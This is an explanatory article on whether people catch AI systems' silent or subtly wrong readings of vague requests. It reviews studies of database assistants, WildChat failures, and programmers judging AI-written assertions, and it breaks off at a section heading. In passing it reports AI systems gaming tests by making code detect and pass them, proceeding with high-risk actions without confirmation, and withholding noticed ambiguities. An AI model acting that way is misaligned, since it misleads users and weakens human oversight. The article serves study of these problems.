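# Can people tell when an AI has misread a vague request?

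## What does it mean for an AI to misread a vague request?

People seldom put everything they want into words, so an AI system that takes requests in ordinary language has to fill in the rest. A common safeguard is to show the person the system's interpretation, or the work based on it, and let them accept or reject it. This safeguard depends on people noticing when an interpretation is close to what they meant but still wrong.

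*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives an example in which an analyst asks a database assistant for "the average rental price per day". There are two films, and each costs $6 to rent, one for two days and the other for six. The assistant can average the films' daily prices ($3 and $1) to get $2.00, or divide the average price ($6) by the average rental length (four days) to get $1.50. Both calculations fit the wording of the request, and neither result looks odd. The analyst needs the $2.00 figure to know what a typical film costs per day, but the $1.50 figure to know what the shop earns per day of rental ($12 over eight days).

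The researchers also ran this request on a sample rental database, asking for the figure by age rating. Of the three ratings whose results they print, G-rated films are the most expensive per day under one calculation and the cheapest under the other. All four AI models in the test averaged the daily prices. Two mentioned that the request left a choice open, and only one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also gave the other figure.

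The analyst's request is *underspecified*, meaning that several outcomes would satisfy it as worded, but the analyst would prefer some to others. Many gaps in requests are harmless because the person would accept any reasonable choice. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 interactive AI systems, treats these gaps separately and gives the example of the volume of a sound added to an audio scene. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) notes that a query can be underspecified in one setting and clear in another. For example, if the analyst's firm has a house rule for averages, and the assistant has access to it, the request is no longer underspecified.

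A *reading* is the meaning a system gives a request, whether it states that meaning or only acts on it. A system makes a *silent choice* when it fills a gap in the request without telling the person that there was a choice. Systems make many silent choices. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) reports that research agents mostly showed no sign of noticing that information was missing. A silent choice can be right, and a person can approve a wrong reading that the system states openly. A *subtly wrong reading* fits the words and looks plausible but differs from what the person wants in a way that matters to them. If the analyst wanted the shop's earnings, $2.00 reflects a subtly wrong reading.

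Some researchers use "underspecified" more narrowly. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the word only for problems where a missing fact would settle the answer, and they treat ambiguity separately. For example, an animal that can swim could be a penguin or a dolphin, and another fact would settle which. The difference hardly matters to a person checking an answer, because in both cases the system has picked one meaning out of several. The broad sense of "underspecified" covers both.

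### How a misreading differs from other failures

An assistant can fail the analyst without misreading the request. It might take a price from the wrong film, which is a factual error. It might choose the intended calculation but get the division wrong, which is a failure of skill. Or it might refuse to answer. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, draws a similar distinction, saying that a system that returns second-quarter numbers when the user asked for the third quarter's has simply failed.

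Spelling out a vague request and asking again can help tell a misreading from a lack of skill. If the assistant now gets it right, it could already do the calculation. Xu and colleagues built their tests on this idea. They wrote three versions of each request, one that leaves the choice open and two that each specify one of the two calculations, and kept everything else the same.

Anyone with the database can find a factual error, such as a wrong price, without knowing anything about the analyst. But nobody can find the misreading by checking the database, because $2.00 is a correct answer to a question that the analyst's words allow, and the only evidence against it is what the analyst wanted.

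Many misreadings are obvious. The Schneier essay imagines an AI agent that is sent for coffee and buys a coffee plantation, which no one would approve by accident. Milder cases appear in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. Claude is meant to take requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, and one who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content rewritten. The most awkward example is a request to edit some code "so the tests don't fail". A system could write code that detects the tests and forces them to pass. This satisfies the literal request, but the user's natural check, running the tests, wouldn't reveal the misreading because they now pass.

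### Why people leave things out

People who make vague requests are often just being brief. They omit details to save words or without noticing, as Saparina and Lapata observe in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025). One of their examples is a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". Someone who means the budget to apply only to the thrillers may not notice that it could also apply to the horror films.

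Other gaps exist because the speaker counts on the listener to fill them. If you ask a friend to get you coffee, you don't have to say that you don't want a bag of raw beans. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores made the same point in 1987 with an exchange, retold in Schneier on Security, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told there is, cannot find it, and learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant. Nobody can list every such exception in advance. People also take some standards so much for granted that they would not mention them even when asked to describe their goals. Askell and colleagues give the example of a programmer who expects a fix to stay in the language the code already uses.

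Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, compared how much of this people leave to a human listener and how much to an AI. They recruited 16 professionals from their own institution, all with extensive experience of AI tools that work for long stretches. Each participant chose a project that would take a few months, then had 20 minutes to describe it for a new colleague and 20 minutes to describe it for an AI system. The descriptions averaged 175 words for the colleague and 346 for the AI.

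The researchers liken the shorter documents, written for colleagues, to a compass and the longer ones, written for the AI, to railway tracks. Participants gave colleagues a goal and left the route open. For the AI they added templates for the output, and many also listed approved sources or points at which the system had to stop and report. A participant planning a home renovation said that for a human he would keep only the first two paragraphs, since anyone worth hiring would know to go to the planning department. Another worried that an AI told to "use a database" would follow the instruction but subtly misread it, setting up something powerful and miserable to maintain where a colleague would have picked a simpler product.

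The study shows what people expect of AI, but nobody ran an AI system on these specifications, so it cannot show that the extra 171 words would have prevented any misreadings. The expectations also date from a time when the researchers named Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 as the state of the art. Longer instructions may not solve the problem. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that stating every requirement did not consistently help the models of that time, partly because they followed instructions imperfectly and partly because requirements can conflict. Even a 346-word specification leaves most of a months-long project open to interpretation.

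Sometimes a person couldn't fill the gaps in their request even if they tried. One of the 16 professionals remarked that people often "don't necessarily have a clear picture" of what they want at the start. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which draws on the design of an interface for the AI discovery system AlphaEvolve, argues that this is typical and that users work out their objective by experimenting. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is formal. The user feels that something is off and suggests "maybe a unique tone?", but can't say what kind when the assistant asks. The next draft is too emotional and the one after that too distant. The user realises only several turns later that they want a narrative that reveals something personal in a composed tone.

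Ram and colleagues separate this case from the one where the person has an answer and has not said it. A direct question can bring out an answer that someone already holds, but it gets nowhere when no answer exists yet. Nor can the system tell from the request alone which sort of gap it faces. (Whether a reading can even be wrong before the person has decided what they want is a hard question in itself.)

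### The clarification loop

A *clarification loop* is an exchange in which the system proposes readings, or asks questions, and the person accepts, rejects or corrects them until work goes ahead. Step by step:

1. The person makes a request.
2. The system forms a reading, or several, and either checks with the person or carries on. If it notices no gap, it may never ask.
3. It shows the person something to respond to.
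4. The person accepts it, rejects it or corrects it.
5. After a rejection or a correction the system revises its reading and goes back to step 3. After an acceptance it goes ahead, and everything it does next builds on the reading that the person approved.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a loop of this kind. According to its documentation, the agent can ask the user one to four questions at a time, each with two to four options, and it stops work until the user replies. Developers can add a free-text box, since the options won't always cover what the user wants. When the agent wants to run a command that needs permission, the user can approve it, approve it with changes, reject it with a reason, or tell the agent to do something else. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) explains why the agent has a separate tool for asking questions. Users found plain-text questions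 slow to answer, and when an early version attached questions to a proposed plan, the user's answers might contradict the plan.

What the person sees at step 3 takes one of four forms, and they ask quite different things of the person. With the rental request they would look like this:

- A restatement: "I averaged each film's daily price." Cortex Analyst, a commercial database assistant from Snowflake, introduces its reading with the words "We interpreted your question as", as Xu and colleagues report. The analyst has to compare the sentence with a wish that they may never have put into words, and to see that "each film's" is the phrase that matters.
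- A question with options: should the assistant average the daily prices, or divide the average price by the average rental length? Now the analyst at least knows that there is a choice. The weak point is the list. Ram and colleagues note that picking from a fixed set works only if the set contains the right answer.
- A concrete case: for two $6 films, one out for two days and one for six, should the answer be $2.00 or $1.50? On bigger jobs the case can be a sample of the work. Petridis and colleagues suggest that an AI writing a literature review could first show one finished paragraph, or do a trial run on a handful of papers, so that the user can recognise problems they would not have foreseen.
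- The finished work: $2.00. The result stands unless the person changes it, and to object the analyst would have to reason back from the number to the calculation.

Systems can show restatements of a request together with finished work. Saparina and Lapata, for example, train a model to list the possible readings of an ambiguous request with an answer to each.

All of this relies on people finding it easier to recognise what they want than to describe it. Ram and colleagues quote Michael Polanyi's line that "we can know more than we can tell". *Recognition-based oversight* means keeping an AI system on course by having people approve or reject what it shows them. For it to work, people must also recognise what they do not want, even when it closely resembles what they do want.

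### Two ways to get the check wrong

A *false acceptance* happens when a person approves a wrong reading or output, and a *false rejection* happens when they turn down a right one. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

Suppose a system proposes 100 readings, of which 90 are right and 10 are subtly wrong. One checker approves all of them. Another rejects eight of the wrong readings but also, out of caution, ten of the right ones. The first checker makes more correct decisions, 90% to 88%, even though it accepts all ten wrong readings and the second accepts only two. Reported separately, the false acceptance rates are 100% and 20%, and the false rejection rates are 0% and 11%. Which checker is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false rejection usually leads to another round of proposing and checking, while a false acceptance sends the work in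 the wrong direction with the person's approval.

Low false acceptance on its own proves little either, because a checker who rejects everything never accepts an error. People who design tests for AI systems guard against the same problem. Xu and colleagues penalize a model for leaving out a valid reading of an open request, and separately for raising a choice the wording has already settled. Schneier on Security warns that, without such safeguards, a model could get a perfect score for avoiding misreadings by refusing to act or by asking the user too many questions.

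Calculating either rate requires knowing which readings were wrong. Experimenters usually give participants an *assigned goal* so that there is a known right answer to score against. Outside the laboratory, the only standard is what the person checking the reading wants, and they may not have fully decided that yet.

### How approval becomes training

People also approve and reject AI outputs long before a user meets the finished system, because developers train models on human judgements.

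Developers pay people called *raters* to judge or compare AI outputs. A rater might see the rental request with two answers, one that gives only $2.00 and a longer one that gives both figures and explains the difference, and pick the one that seems better. Because the rater did not write the request, they have to guess what the analyst wanted, much as the model did.

*Preference data* are the records of these choices, whether made by raters or users. A typical record contains the request, the competing outputs and the one the person chose. It usually doesn't include what the analyst wanted.

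A *reward model* is a separate model that developers train on preference data to predict which output people will prefer, by giving each output a score. In the standard set-up, if one output scores *d* points higher than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73%.

*RLHF*, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, then uses the reward model in place of the rater. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. If raters tend to approve a certain kind of wrong reading, the reward model can learn to score it highly. Kim and colleagues point out that this sort of training also rewards a full answer to a single message, as though the message contained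 every detail that mattered. This gives the model little incentive to ask the analyst which average they meant.

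## How often does a wrong reading pass without anyone saying so?

Outside the laboratory, people seldom formally check how an AI system has read their request. They look at the answer, then object, carry on or leave. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to count how often such exchanges go wrong without the user showing it. They used 100,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from WildChat, a public collection of transcripts from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations.

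Three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) tagged each transcript with signals such as "user corrects AI" or "silent assumption". Opus then used the tags to classify each conversation by whether it had failed and whether the user had reacted. A failure is *visible* if the user corrects the system, complains or repeats the request, and *invisible* otherwise. By this measure, 63% of the conversations contained some failure and 79% of the failures were invisible, so about half of all the conversations went wrong without any sign from the user.

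Many of these failures are not misreadings. Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible ones into eight overlapping kinds, including the "confidence trap", where the system states something false and the user believes it. The most relevant kind here is the *silent mismatch*, where the system pursues a different goal from the user's but its response is plausible enough that neither side flags the difference. This is close to a subtly wrong reading that nobody points out. Silent mismatches are among the three most common kinds and occur in more than 7,600 of the 100,000 conversations, or over 12% of the failures. They cluster in creative writing and, less strongly, in interface design. Visible failures are most over-represented in software development, where users can often see that the code doesn't work.

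Taken at face value, that is at least one silent mismatch in every 13 conversations. The figure is useful because almost nobody else has tried to count these mismatches in ordinary use, but it is much less reliable than it looks.

### What a user's silence is worth

In the sample for an earlier version of the study, 63.5% of the WildChat conversations had a single user message. Someone who sends one message has no opportunity to react to the answer, so any failure in such a conversation is invisible more or less by definition. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with several messages, the share of failures that were invisible fell from 79% to 50%. The 50% figure is the better measure of how often users let a failure pass when they could have objected.

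Even there, users can still notice an "invisible" failure. In the most common kind, the "walkaway", the user's need goes unmet and the user stops writing. Many of these people presumably saw that the answer was no good and went elsewhere. Whether a user left disappointed or fooled makes no difference to a company that monitors complaints, but it is crucial to a safeguard that depends on people recognising what they don't want, because the disappointed user did recognise it.

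The 63% depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The later version counts almost anything short of a good outcome. The earlier version counted only conversations that the annotating model had tagged as failing the user's goal, which made up 18% of 168,563. The share of failures that were invisible hardly changed between the two versions (78% and 79%), so it seems to be the more robust finding, although both figures include all the one-message conversations.

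A viral template for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney may also have pushed the failure rate up. It spread in 2023 and mostly didn't work with the models of the time, whose output often failed to match what the user had specified. The template accounts for 4,335 of the 27,000 conversations in a later sample, all from before October 2024, and for about a quarter of the sample in those months. Potts and Sudhof describe discovering it during the later work, so the earlier 63% probably includes conversations that used it.

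The annotating models had only the transcript, so they had to infer the user's goal from the same vague words as the original system. An annotator that infers the same wrong goal as the system will count the misreading as a success. For example, an annotator shown the rental request and the answer $2.00 would very likely find no error. An annotator can also infer a goal the user never had and report a mismatch where there was none. Nobody asked the users what they meant, so it is unknown which error is more common.

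Agreement between the annotators gives some idea of how reliable the labels are. The usual measure is kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. When the annotators had both the transcript and the tags, kappa was 0.77 for whether a conversation had failed and how visibly, and 0.60 for whether it contained a silent mismatch. For the "silent assumption" tag, kappa was only 0.20. The annotators agreed on that tag 81% of the time, but it is fairly rare, and two annotators who seldom apply a tag will often agree even if they interpret it differently.

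The researchers also have a commercial interest. Both work at Bigspin AI (Potts is also at Stanford), and TWiT's *Can Your AI Be Failing Silently* describes the company as using specialised models to detect signs of trouble that standard monitoring misses. A high count of invisible failures would help that business. But the researchers published their code and data, and they report the weak agreement figures themselves.

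Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, used the later sample, which runs to July 2025, to study which users stay silent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how skilfully each user worked with the AI. Among the least skilled users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most skilled. The most skilled users had failures in more of their conversations (64%, compared with 24% for the least skilled), apparently because they attempted harder tasks and pushed back when the results were poor.

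This result may not show that practice teaches people to spot wrong readings, because the skill ratings partly overlap with the measure of visible failure. Passive acceptance of the AI's output was the strongest single mark of low skill, and a user who passively accepts everything can't produce a visible failure. Skill still predicted visibility after the researchers adjusted for conversation length and task complexity, but such adjustments can't remove the overlap. A less circular and more worrying result from the same analysis is that users are less likely to react to a failure when the task is more complex, with conversation length and skill held fixed.

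### Newer models on the same requests

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often failed in ways that current systems do not, so Potts and Sudhof reran part of the study with newer models. They gave 2,000 one-message requests from WildChat to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, then had the responses annotated as before. The failure rate was 41.7% in the original conversations and under 10% for the newer models.

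That improvement is bigger than the researchers had expected. In the earlier version of the study, they had Claude Opus examine 1,044 failures and estimated that 94% of those caused by the interaction, rather than by a lack of ability, would persist with a more capable model. On the rerun, the total fell by more than three quarters.

Potts and Sudhof also report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user saw the new responses, so nobody could have corrected them or complained. Although the rerun can show how often newer models fail on old requests, we can't use it to learn how often people let the errors pass.

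The tags for individual problems are more informative. Comparing the old responses with those from Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Problem | Original responses | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering off topic | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Stalled conversation | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| Answering without clarifying | 39.5% | 21.7% |
| Silent assumption | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Delivering more than the user asked for | 17.2% | 27.9% |

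The clumsy failures have nearly disappeared, but silent assumptions have declined by only 37%. Agreement between annotators was low (kappa of 0.20), so the exact percentages are unreliable. However, the same annotators judged both sets of responses, which makes the contrast with the other problems harder to dismiss. The contrast is also unsurprising, because a model can become much better at doing tasks without becoming more likely to state how it interpreted them.

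Answering without clarifying was probably harmless in most of these cases. Sonnet did so in 21.7% of its responses but failed in fewer than 10%, so the annotators must have considered more than half of the unclarified answers acceptable. The missing details that matter are the ones that change the answer, and these are hard to find in old transcripts, which don't record what users meant.

### When both readings are known

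Xu and colleagues avoided this problem with their matched requests, one open and two that each specify one version of a calculation. Code generated the underlying database queries, so there was no doubt about what each one calculated, and Claude Opus 5.5 worded the requests. The versions differ in the kinds of choices that lead models to make mistakes on real questions, such as whether a top-ten list should include someone tied for tenth place, whether "how many" means patients or lab records, and whether a cutoff includes the cutoff value itself.

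Two of the researchers read the 307 sets of requests that passed the automatic checks, without seeing any model's results, and kept a set only if a reasonable analyst could have meant either version. After a further check that both ways of resolving such choices appear in real benchmark questions, 204 sets remained.

The four models tested answered the specific requests correctly 80 to 98% of the time. On the open requests, a model got full credit for returning both readings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this in 58% of the sets where it had answered both specific requests correctly. The corresponding figures were 48% for GPT-6 Sol, 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15% for GPT-6 Luna.

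Giving both answers is a demanding standard, and a plain warning that the request could mean two things would protect a user fairly well. Depending on the model, the models gave no such warning in 30 to 62% of all the sets, and the user would have received only a plausible figure. This happened even though the prompt included instructions to state any consequential assumption that the request didn't settle, and to supply queries for other readings that the request supported. An analyst who types a question into a chat window without such instructions would presumably be warned less often.

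The models mostly left out readings they could compute. In 72 to 94% of the sets where a model missed a reading, the same model computed it correctly when asked for that reading alone.

The models clearly picked up on the difference between open requests and specific ones, where the wording leaves nothing to decide, but not reliably enough. They flagged the choice in 38 to 70% of open requests, while on specific requests each model called the choice open at most once in 204 tries. Size helped somewhat, as the larger model from each company returned both readings about two to three times as often as the smaller one.

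Models did especially badly with ties. Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings for 68% of the sets about how to average, but for only one of the 22 about ties, and no other model did so for more than one. A request for the ten largest values doesn't mention ties, and the choice is made in a single database command that cuts the list off at ten rows. Models did better with cutoffs, where the request draws attention to the boundary. So the system is least likely to mention gaps that aren't visible in the wording, and there is little reason to expect users to do better with those.

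Choices this small can matter a good deal. Xu and colleagues cite an influential economics study that reported that high public debt slows growth. It averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as a country with many. With corrected data and equal weight for every year, average growth in the high-debt countries was 2.2% a year instead of -0.1%.

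When a model described how it had understood the request, the description matched its actual query in 99 to 100% of responses. So a person who checks the stated reading is checking what the system actually did, at least for short database queries. But the statement often gives no sign that the request could be read another way.

The study's percentages describe what a system does when a request leaves open a choice that changes the answer. They don't give a rate for everyday requests, because the researchers selected only tests that contained such a choice. The study also had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would notice the choice unprompted.

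### Tests that can't see the problem

To estimate roughly how common such gaps are, Xu and colleagues used BIRD, a large set of database questions that developers use to score models. They found 664 questions in its development set that were open to a second reading. For 156 of those, about one in ten of the whole development set, the second reading gave a different answer. Two of the researchers checked 137 candidate questions by hand and accepted the second reading in 79, so the true share may be nearer 6%.

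The differences can be large. One question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a particular partner bank. BIRD's official answer is 2,260, which counts an account once for every matching record. Counting each account only once gives 55. Another question asks for the tallest superhero. Two are tied, but the official answer names only one.

BIRD accepts only the official answer. On the 79 questions left after the hand check, the four models scored 25%, which rose to 57% when either reading was accepted. Many answers marked wrong were therefore based on a legitimate reading that the question writers hadn't chosen. The writers' preferences also vary between benchmarks. When a question asks for an extreme value, the official answers written for BIRD and for Spider (a similar benchmark) give a single row more than 90% of the time, while those in two older question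 sets that Spider took over do so in 21 cases out of 247.

A model that silently guesses the benchmark authors' reading gets the same mark as one that points out the choice and gives both answers. Developers who follow these scores can't see silent choices and have no reason to reduce them. Users can't learn to predict the choices either. On the tie and counting requests that Xu and colleagues constructed, the models mostly chose the reading that benchmark authors favour, but on BIRD's own tie and counting questions, 90 answers matched the alternative reading and 37 matched the official one.

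*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, a 2026 paper, argues for measuring *task alignment*, the process by which a user and a system reach a shared understanding of the intended task, separately from the system's ability to carry the task out. Its proposed metrics track whether an exchange with the user improves the system's beliefs about what the user wants. They would pick up a system that asks good questions and learns from the replies, but they don't measure whether the user knows what the system has assumed, which a shared understanding also requires.

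### Models that notice and don't ask

A system can also ask the user to clarify a vague request. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. For example, "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" has different answers in the United States and Britain. In one condition the models just answered the questions, and in another they had to say whether each question was ambiguous.

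When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models correctly identified around 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply answering questions, they almost never pointed out the ambiguity. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only for about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often. The passages seem to have led the models to treat the questions as answerable, even though the user's intention was still unclear.

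Su and Cardie conclude that the models detect when a question is ambiguous but don't show it. They suggest that training on human ratings causes this, because raters reward answers that seem useful. The evidence that the models detect ambiguity is weaker than the paper's title implies. Many of them also labeled a large share of the clear questions ambiguous, and a model that labels nearly everything ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous questions without understanding much. GPT-4 leaned toward labeling questions clear and caught only 15 to 27% of the ambiguous ones. Xu and colleagues' study controls for such biases much better because it includes specific requests, and the models there did distinguish open requests from settled ones.

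The ten models are also old (the newest were from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generations), and a model that rarely asks for clarification isn't necessarily choosing a reading silently. It may give both the American and the British date, for example. Still, the two studies differ in almost everything, from the kind of question to the age of the models, and both found systems that could detect when a request had more than one reading but often didn't say so.

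A wrong guess about trivia does little harm. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that act on files, databases and online services. They took tasks that models could complete with full instructions, then removed details, made the wording ambiguous, built in false assumptions or obscured the goal. The agents' performance dropped by about 40%. The agents could ask for a missing detail, offer the user a list of options or request confirmation before a risky step, but in 70% of cases they went ahead with high-risk actions instead.

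The 70% doesn't carry over directly to misreadings of vague requests, because the users in that study were AI models playing five personalities, from precise to impulsive, and a false assumption isn't the same as a vague request. The study does show agents failing to ask when they had the option. Asking improved results in settings where the agent could inspect the system it was working on, but made them worse with online services whose workings it couldn't see. Bao and colleagues attribute the worse results to the agent having too much text to keep track of.

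Developers' written rules don't necessarily forbid a model from choosing a reading without telling the user. Anthropic's constitution sets a standard for choosing a reading, which is to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. A model can meet that standard by picking the most likely meaning and be right most of the time, yet still leave some users with a wrong reading that nobody has pointed out to them.

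Those users are unlikely to notice the misreading on their own. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that the gaps in a request tend to fall where the answer seemed obvious to the user. An analyst who never thought of a second way to average has no reason to wonder which one the system used, especially when the number looks correct.

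## Do people catch a wrong reading when they are asked to check it?

Asking people to check a reading at least alerts them that it could be wrong. To find out how much that helps, researchers give people a goal, show them right and wrong attempts at it, and count how often they accept a wrong attempt or reject a right one. Hardly any of these experiments use readings of vague requests. Most use something else that an AI system might show a person for approval, such as a plan, a command, a database query or a formal statement of what a program should do. Any of these can look like what the person wanted and still be wrong.

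The most direct evidence comes from programmers. AI systems write code faster than people can carefully read it, so some researchers have proposed that people review short *assertions* instead. An assertion is a line of code that checks that something is true of a program's output and raises an error if it isn't. Approving an assertion in effect means approving a reading of what the program is for. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well programmers judge assertions written by an AI.

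Eighty-six people who could read Python, two thirds of them professional developers, each judged about ten assertions written by a language model. For each assertion, they saw a short function and a written description of what it should do, and decided whether the assertion correctly captured the function's behaviour. They could assume that the function was right. An assertion counted as wrong if it would raise an error for at least one correct output. About half were wrong, and the errors were models' actual mistakes rather than ones the researchers had planted.

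Participants accepted 73.9% of the right assertions and rejected 49.0% of the wrong ones. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 5, stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 whether the assertion was right or wrong and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

The programmers did somewhat better than chance, although they caught just 49% of the wrong assertions. They accepted 74% of the right assertions and 51% of the wrong ones, whereas a coin toss would accept both equally often. Their approval was therefore some evidence that an assertion was right, but how far it can be trusted also depends on how common wrong readings are.

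Participants took 97 seconds on average to accept a wrong assertion and 123 seconds to reject one. For correct assertions, accepting and rejecting took almost the same time. The researchers found no sign that programming experience, Python skill, practice with assertions or use of language models made people more accurate.

### A wrong assertion that almost everyone accepted

The gap between right and wrong assertions was largest for a function called "common", which takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. Ninety-two percent of participants accepted the right assertion, which requires every returned element to be in both lists and the result to be sorted and free of duplicates.

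The wrong assertion rebuilds the expected answer and compares it with the function's output. To rebuild the answer, it keeps each element of the first list that is also in the second list and appears exactly once in the output, then sorts the result. Only 10% of participants rejected the assertion.

The assertion fails when the first list contains a repeat. Suppose the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4. The only shared element is 1, so the function correctly returns a single 1. The assertion keeps both 1s from the first list, because 1 appears exactly once in the output. It then compares the output with 1, 1 and raises an error, even though the output is correct.

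This assertion looks almost entirely right. It refers to both lists, sorts, and includes an "exactly once" condition that resembles the requirement for no repeats. It also passes both worked examples in the function's description. One example contains a repeated number, but the repeat is in the second list, where it doesn't make the assertion fail. A programmer who carefully tried the assertion on these examples would have been reassured.

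Participants had similar trouble with a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The wrong assertion was meant to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skips every pair of equal numbers, so it fails on a list whose only close pair is the same number twice. Eighteen percent of participants caught the error.

The percentages for single assertions rest on about 14 judgements each. These programmers didn't accept every assertion they saw. For a function that deals with matching parentheses, 82% rejected the wrong assertion, but only 18% accepted the right one. They seem to have judged assertions by how they looked, which usually led them to accept and occasionally to reject.

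The wording of the question may also have caused some of the false rejections. Under the study's definition, an assertion is right if it accepts every correct output, even if it also accepts some incorrect ones. For example, the right assertion for "common" would accept an empty list every time. Someone who thought that "capturing" a function's behaviour meant capturing all of it could reasonably have rejected that assertion. The researchers asked about completeness in a separate question, which should have limited the confusion.

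### Explanations, and how people checked

Some of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English, much like a restatement in a clarification loop. Comments made no significant difference to accuracy, even when they matched the assertion exactly, although the researchers had registered a prediction that comments would help. People spent longer on assertions with exact comments (about 115 seconds, compared with 94 without a comment).

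Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions did some harm. For the correct "common" assertion, an incomplete comment mentioned that the elements were in both lists and in order, but not that they were unique. Participants were right 54% of the time with incomplete comments and 63% with no comment. The size of the harm is uncertain because the statistically significant difference is between incomplete and exact comments (p = 0.037, without correction for multiple tests). There is stronger evidence that incomplete comments raised confidence, which was 3.99 with no comment and 4.25 with an incomplete one (p = 0.005).

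This matters when an AI chooses one reading of a request without saying so. The database assistants that Xu and colleagues tested nearly always described their queries accurately, but often didn't mention that the request could mean something else. If people react to such descriptions as these programmers did, one that leaves out the crucial detail could make users more certain without making them better at checking.

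To see how people reach their verdicts, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each, three wrong and two right, all with exact comments. In 31 of the 50 cases, the programmer started from the description or the comment and then looked for confirmation in the code. Many compared the text with the code one condition at a time, and one noticed this way that an assertion was "entirely missing the integer criterion". This method works well when a condition is missing, but it helps much less with "common", where every condition seems to be there and the mistake is in what one of them counts.

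A counterexample would have exposed any of the wrong assertions, but participants mostly looked for one only after they had become suspicious. They judged an assertion wrong 29 times and used a counterexample in 18 of those cases, 14 times to confirm an impression they already had. One programmer who was going by intuition said, "I can't think of how I'm not right." Intuition played a part in 12 verdicts, and 7 of those were wrong.

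These ten people did much better than the original 86. They got 11 of 50 verdicts wrong, and the totals imply that they accepted 6 of 30 wrong assertions (20%) and rejected 5 of 20 right ones (25%). The five functions included the three with the most lopsided results in the main experiment, so easy material doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps having to explain a verdict to a listener makes people check more thoroughly, though ten people are far too few to establish that.

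The assertions came from older models such as GPT-3.5, and the functions were only a few lines long. The researchers expect their findings to hold for newer models because the results concern human understanding. That is reasonable, but newer models may make different mistakes, and the experiment did not test whether those are easier or harder to spot.

### Rules for a game-playing agent

Many engineers believe people can check what an autonomous system will do by reading its rules in formal logic. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked at 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested them on people. So they ran a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

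Participants saw the starting position for a game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of rules for the blue team. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and when. Participants could answer that the rules were valid, meaning that *every* plan that obeyed them would win, that no plan could obey them, or that they allowed a plan that would lose. Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for each right answer, with a bonus for the best score.

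Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Picking among the three answers at random would give 33%. However, half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, better than the average participant.

Participants were biased towards saying yes. They were mostly right about valid rule sets and mostly wrong about rule sets that allowed a loss. The difference between right and wrong answers was large in both cases (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations). The results for rule sets that allowed a loss don't translate directly into a false acceptance rate, because participants who rejected the rules for the wrong reason were also scored as wrong.

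Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy, as it was only 0.09 standard deviations higher when participants were right. People who knew formal methods tended to score better, but they were highly confident whether or not they were right. Some cases presented the rules as English text or as a decision tree instead of a formula. Participants liked the English best, but the format had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

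Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. If so, they were checking whether the rules could lead to a win, which is much easier than checking whether the rules always would. Programmers who approved the wrong "common" assertion may have done something similar by trying it on an ordinary pair of lists.

People with training show the bias too. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers trained in a related logic judged whether a particular sequence of events obeyed a formula. Accuracy was higher on this simpler task, but they too had more trouble when the right answer was no.

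### Plans and results from an AI agent

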